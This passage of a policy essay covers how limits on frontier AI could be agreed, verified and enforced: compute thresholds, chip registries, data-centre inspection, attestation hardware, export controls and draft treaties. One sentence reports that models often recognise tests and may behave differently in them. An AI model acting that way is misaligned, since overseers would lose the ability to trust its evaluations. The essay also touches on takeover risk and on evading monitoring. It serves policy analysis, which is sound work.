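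American competition law makes it risky for the companies to agree on a pace among themselves. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They claim the companies formed an illegal agreement when the leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly backed Amodei's first essay on the day he published it, and that this agreement would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Associated Press, 2026) or, according to a longer version of the story, to a company choosing on its own to slow down (Huamani, 2026).

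Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin safety work. The court has not yet decided whether publicly exchanging support amounts to an agreement. Even so, the case strengthens the argument for letting legislators decide the pace, since a company can obey a legal limit without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

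### Ozone, climate or nuclear weapons

The best argument for comparing AI with ozone is that only a few companies build frontier AI. In a 2024 forum thread that Dlal started to celebrate the Montreal Protocol, one commenter objected that ozone was an exceptionally easy problem, with few factories and simple substitutes. Another replied that the handful of companies building frontier AI were all in one country and that pausing them for a while "wouldn't actually be that hard". Chinese models have since come within about three months of the frontier, which weakens that reply. Frontier AI also lacks a substitute, which weakens the comparison further, because cheap substitutes distinguished the historical successes from the failures more than the small number of producers did.

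AI, like fossil fuel, is useful almost everywhere, which supports the comparison with climate change. Each year more companies build their work around AI and more investors depend on its growth, so a limit becomes more expensive the longer it is delayed. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American shares since ChatGPT appeared. Climate negotiators also had to ask countries for large, certain sacrifices to prevent a harm whose size was disputed. But greenhouse gases come from billions of engines, boilers and animals, while only a few companies can train a frontier model. A limit on carbon dioxide also affects nearly every household, whereas a limit on training would leave most existing uses of AI alone.

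Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for the rivalry between states over AI. A government may fear an enemy's AI more than its own, and both technologies need scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium and advanced chips). Vermeer argues that the nuclear model may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to build and depends on equipment others can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he thinks the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide. Critics in Hatz's review object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and is mostly developed by private companies. The comparison also fails in an important way if the warnings about loss of control are right. A government can decide whether to use a bomb it has built, but an AI that nobody can control would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to its enemies.

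Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where the cases differ, because past failures can show what to avoid. Boudreaux and colleagues draw such a lesson from the Baruch Plan, which they say the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. Amodei wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. He has security reasons for doing both, but Chinese leaders could easily see the offer the way the Soviet government saw Baruch's.

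## Whether limits on frontier AI could be checked and enforced

The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because of problems with verification, which could be just as big an obstacle to limits on AI. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that verification might make an agreement infeasible even if governments agreed on the rules. The difficulty depends on what the agreement limits.

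| What the agreement limits | What outsiders can see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production at a few factories, and much of the trade | Companies already own millions of them |
| Data centres | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power use | The outside does not show what the chips are doing |
| Training compute | Nothing directly, but chip numbers and running time give an upper limit | Checking a particular run takes records or access |
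| Tested capabilities | Test results, if the developer gives testers access | Tests can miss dangers |
| Deployment | Products on public sale | Companies also use models internally before release |

Most treaty proposals limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. It is roughly

$$C = N \times s \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ is the useful operations each performs per second, and $t$ is the running time in seconds. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second during training. A run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would keep 1,000 of them busy for 29 days, or 16 of them for about five years. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can therefore work out the largest run it could complete in a given time without learning anything about the model.

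Some laws already use compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU nor the United States nor Britain has set up an independent way to check the figures companies report.

### Keeping track of chips

A chip registry would give each advanced AI chip an identity number and record its movements from factory to data centre to scrapyard. It would show who owns enough chips for a large training run.

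New chips would be fairly easy to register because so few companies make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the supply depends on three makers of high-speed memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

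No international registry of frontier AI chips exists yet, but public information already shows who owns most of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched just 15 per cent of the chips to the buildings that house them, though it looked only for large sites. Intelligence agencies could probably find more. Even so, a registry would depend at first on owners declaring the chips they already have.

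A registry also has to detect when chips move. Under one proposal, a trusted server would send a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security hardware that could support the check, but nobody has yet built the network. According to Ammann's *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, the sponsors of an American bill, the Chip Security Act, wanted to make location checks compulsory to prevent smuggling.

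### Inspecting data centres

Satellites can spot the cooling equipment of a large data centre, and its power use roughly indicates how much computing it does. Neither shows whether the chips are training a model or simulating the climate. Inspectors could count the chips, compare them with the registry and install cameras and meters. Ansari rates inspection as possible with existing technology. Governments still need an agency with trained staff and a legal right to enter.

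Software could help between visits. In tests, programs that monitored power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested such programs against operators who want to mislead them, and the software would probably be less accurate in a treaty dispute.

Small or dispersed sites are harder to detect because they look like ordinary buildings and employ few people. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed agreements and concluded that governments could monitor declared sites and track new chips, but that finding undeclared chips would become impractical as the compute needed for a dangerous model fell. They also found that the agreements' designers had focused more on declared sites than on hidden ones.

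Inspection also poses a political problem, because an inspector who can tell what a data centre is training may learn how the company trains its models or what the country's armed forces want them for. Stalin's government faced a similar dilemma over the inspection of uranium plants. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that attempts to solve this problem can make it worse. Restricting inspectors protects secrets but leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI would help inspectors find violations in the data they collect, but it would also help them work out secrets from it.

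A government could start with less intrusive checks. AMC Insights (2026) compared arms control agreements and found that riskier weapons often, but not always, came with closer oversight. It concluded that, as risk rises, an AI agreement could more easily add checks than make each one more intrusive.

### Checking a reported training run

A rule could require companies to report every large training run in advance, including its size and purpose. Inspectors would need a way to test whether those reports were true. Researchers have proposed that developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, along with a record of the data used. An inspector could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the run and check whether the results match the saved copies.

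The inspector would need to repeat only part of the run. Suppose a developer divides the run into 1,000 segments and misreports 20 of them. An inspector who repeats 100 segments at random has about an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one of the misreported segments. But this checks only the work that the developer declared, and Ansari considers the methods too immature for a treaty.

A complementary approach looks for undeclared work by recording all the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, describes how this would work:

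1. A recorder on the data centre's connection to the outside world takes a digital fingerprint of all traffic and notes the time. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data changes.
2. The company keeps its own records of the work it declared.
3. If an inspector later asks, the company shows that the declared work produces the same fingerprints.

Neither the inspector nor the company would have to trust the other's chips. This matters because rivals may accept physical inspection but are unlikely to agree on a chip that both trust, as the forum post *If you can't trust, then verify* argues.

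Small pilot projects have begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's own system for repeating computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site run by another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo builds this equipment and has an interest in promoting it, and a single rack is much smaller than a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips.

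### Chips that report on themselves

Some researchers want chips to count their own operations and produce a signed record that outsiders can check, a process called attestation. The record could show that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the model or its data. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Customers can also verify that the chip is running approved software. Frontier training would require this feature to work across many chips at once, which, according to Ansari, it did not do as of April 2026.

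One proposed design would spread 10,000 small security circuits across a chip, which would stop working unless an authority kept renewing its licence. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so together they would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion, or 0.5 per cent. The chip has enough room for them, but nobody has built a working prototype of such controls.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and the hardware another four years to spread widely enough. Even if the companies started now, it would not be widespread before the middle of 2032, well beyond the three years in which Christiano sees a high risk of an AI takeover. An agreement that took effect sooner would have to rely on inspectors, registries and company records.

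### Why test results are weak triggers

Governments could agree to stop when a model showed a particular dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen. This seems more sensible than counting operations because it targets the ability people fear, but test results are harder to interpret than ozone measurements. Other scientists could check those measurements by satellite even while they disagreed about what caused the Antarctic hole.

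An AI test measures how well a model does on tasks the testers chose. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that changing the wording of a test can significantly change the result, and that testers cannot foresee every way a model could do harm. Models also often recognise tests and may behave differently in them. A high score can also mislead, since a model that answers biology questions correctly may not be able to help a beginner make a weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

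Compute is easier to measure but only indirectly related to danger. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer compute as a trigger because regulators can apply it before a dangerous ability appears. They accept that better algorithms will make any fixed limit outdated. If algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level within three years to keep the same effect. They suggest using a broad set of tests to decide when to lower the limit.

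An AI agreement would need a quick way to tighten its limits. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues think regulators may have to revise thresholds every couple of months. Even the Montreal Protocol's adjustments take longer than that to come into effect. Nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, much smaller uncertainty about where the danger began was enough to destroy cooperation.

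### What happens after a breach

Earlier treaties offer several models for dealing with countries that cheat. The table draws mainly on *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

| Agreement | Means of checking | Response to a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspections by the IAEA | Report to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | An opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002, and sanctions followed |
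| New START, on American and Russian nuclear weapons | Mutual inspections, satellites and data exchange | Talks, or withdrawal | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Short-notice inspections that members cannot refuse | Loss of some membership rights | Syria used chemical weapons and lost some of its rights |
| Montreal Protocol | Company and customs records, measurements of the air | Trade restrictions | China closed illegal CFC-11 plants after outsiders traced the emissions |

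Proposals for an AI agency usually copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can inspect and report but cannot punish. Any punishment would be left to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Such an agency might help restrain smaller countries, but the two leading powers would have to restrain each other.

The main threat countries could use to deter cheating would be to resume the AI race, and it would work only if they could detect a breach quickly. Belfield notes that the largest models take months to train. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. If detection took a year, the country that cheated might gain an advantage its rival could not overcome.

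Inspectors with access to a site could also shut it down by cutting the power. Some designers would go further and require several governments to approve each large training run with digital keys. Ansari considers this idea speculative and expects many countries to reject any system that lets foreigners disable their chips.

### Chip controls as trade measures

The United States already uses access to chips as leverage. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments, according to BIS (2026), the American export control agency.

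According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose parent is based there. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for some American companies.

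The restrictions on American chips resemble the Montreal Protocol's trade measures in that both deny a scarce product to certain countries. But a country could escape the Montreal restrictions by joining the treaty, whereas China has no offer of unrestricted access to American chips in return for accepting a limit on dangerous AI. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* describes the aim of the Biden administration's controls as making the American lead in computing power as large as possible. A closer precedent than Montreal is CoCom, the Cold War arrangement through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the present controls with it.

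In Barrett's model, a trade penalty gives a country a reason to join only if joining ends the penalty. In the earlier example with 50 members, joining raised a country's payoff from 45 to 47.5 because it escaped a penalty of 5. If members kept imposing the penalty after the country joined, its payoff from joining would be only 42.5, and it would stay out. A penalty that applies whatever the country does would still give it a reason to make its own chips.

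Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency certified that they regulated frontier AI properly. This incentive to join might work well for countries that cannot make such chips. It would be harder to offer China the same terms, because American officials fear its military use of AI as well as accidents. The incentive would also weaken as Chinese chips improved.

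In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that limits both countries. The threat would work as intended only if Chinese leaders believed that the United States would lift the restrictions if China agreed, which is hard to promise while American policy is to stay ahead.

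### From warnings to a near-ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out one of the strictest designs. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that

- banned training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP,
- required approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$,
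- kept any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in monitored sites, and
- restricted research that could bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect.

People could keep using existing models, but developers would have to train new ones with much less compute than they have already used. The ceiling on training compute is below the estimated amount used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It is deliberately low because nobody knows how much compute is safe. Enforcing it would require monitoring far more sites than a limit on only the largest runs would.

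The research restrictions are the least convincing part. Scientists can develop ideas without a data centre, so officials would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find out who was working on what. Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admit that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaks of secrets and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they consider this better than a race to superintelligence. Their argument depends on the view that AI developers are not on course to solve alignment in time, and someone who thinks the risk is much lower could reasonably reject it.

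Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to pass audits of their models, security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause work that was too risky. This would allow more development, but the institutes would have to rely partly on tests that Scholefield and colleagues call immature.

Belfield's plan combines chip access with an agency modelled on the IAEA, and he expects it to take years or decades to build. It also includes an American-led project to train frontier models with allies. China could see this as another version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a few countries keep nuclear weapons while the others agree not to have them.

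Daley examines a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China could continue building but would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. Each would get warning of what the other was doing. A country that expected a lasting advantage from being first might still not want this, because the warning would help its rival catch up. Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a lead will last. That may be the case now, since Chinese open-weight models are only about three months behind the best public American ones.

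Some proposals are meant to work without trust between the United States and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends the more modest "AI safety in parallel". In November a group that included American and Chinese researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses how the two countries could turn safety goals into checkable claims and jointly develop the methods for checking them. Joint development could make the equipment easier for both countries to trust, just as EMEP's centres in Oslo and Moscow made acid rain measurements easier to trust.

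In September, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) described two arrangements that could give such work an official forum. But these arrangements, like the treaties that followed Chernobyl, set no limits.

### How an agreement would end

Most proposals would eventually lift the restrictions. Finke examined how earlier treaties could end and found that none specified what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a member could leave.

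| Agreement | Duration | Notice for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | About 14 years, then until a member gave notice | 2 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months |
| START (1991) | 15 years, renewable | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after an initial 3 years |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 5 years, renewable for 2 | 4 months |

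Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign a limit on training compute, while some less capable countries stay out. During the agreement's five-year term, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to address loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

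A condition for lifting the limits that is both easy to check and informative is hard to find. A five-year term would be easy to check, but its end would not show that AI had become safe. Governments could also wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but good behaviour by limited models is weak evidence about more powerful ones. Progress in safety research would be more relevant, but experts disagree about how much would be enough. Finke therefore leaves the choice until later, much as the Vienna Convention left limits on CFCs to a later protocol, but his agreement would restrict AI while the talks continued.

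The four months' notice roughly matches the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. It would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. Finke recommends the exit clause mainly for that reason and would leave it out if every capable country joined. But a short notice period makes each member less sure that the others will stay, and a country could prepare to leave before giving notice.

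The five-year term has a similar weakness. Companies that expected the limit to end could stockpile chips and plan large training runs for the day it expired. A member that wanted to resume could refuse every proposed condition and then oppose an extension. By the estimates Ansari cites, five years is also too short to develop chips that verifiably record how they are used and install them in most data centres. If those estimates are right, governments would have to decide whether to renew the agreement before they had the best means of checking compliance.
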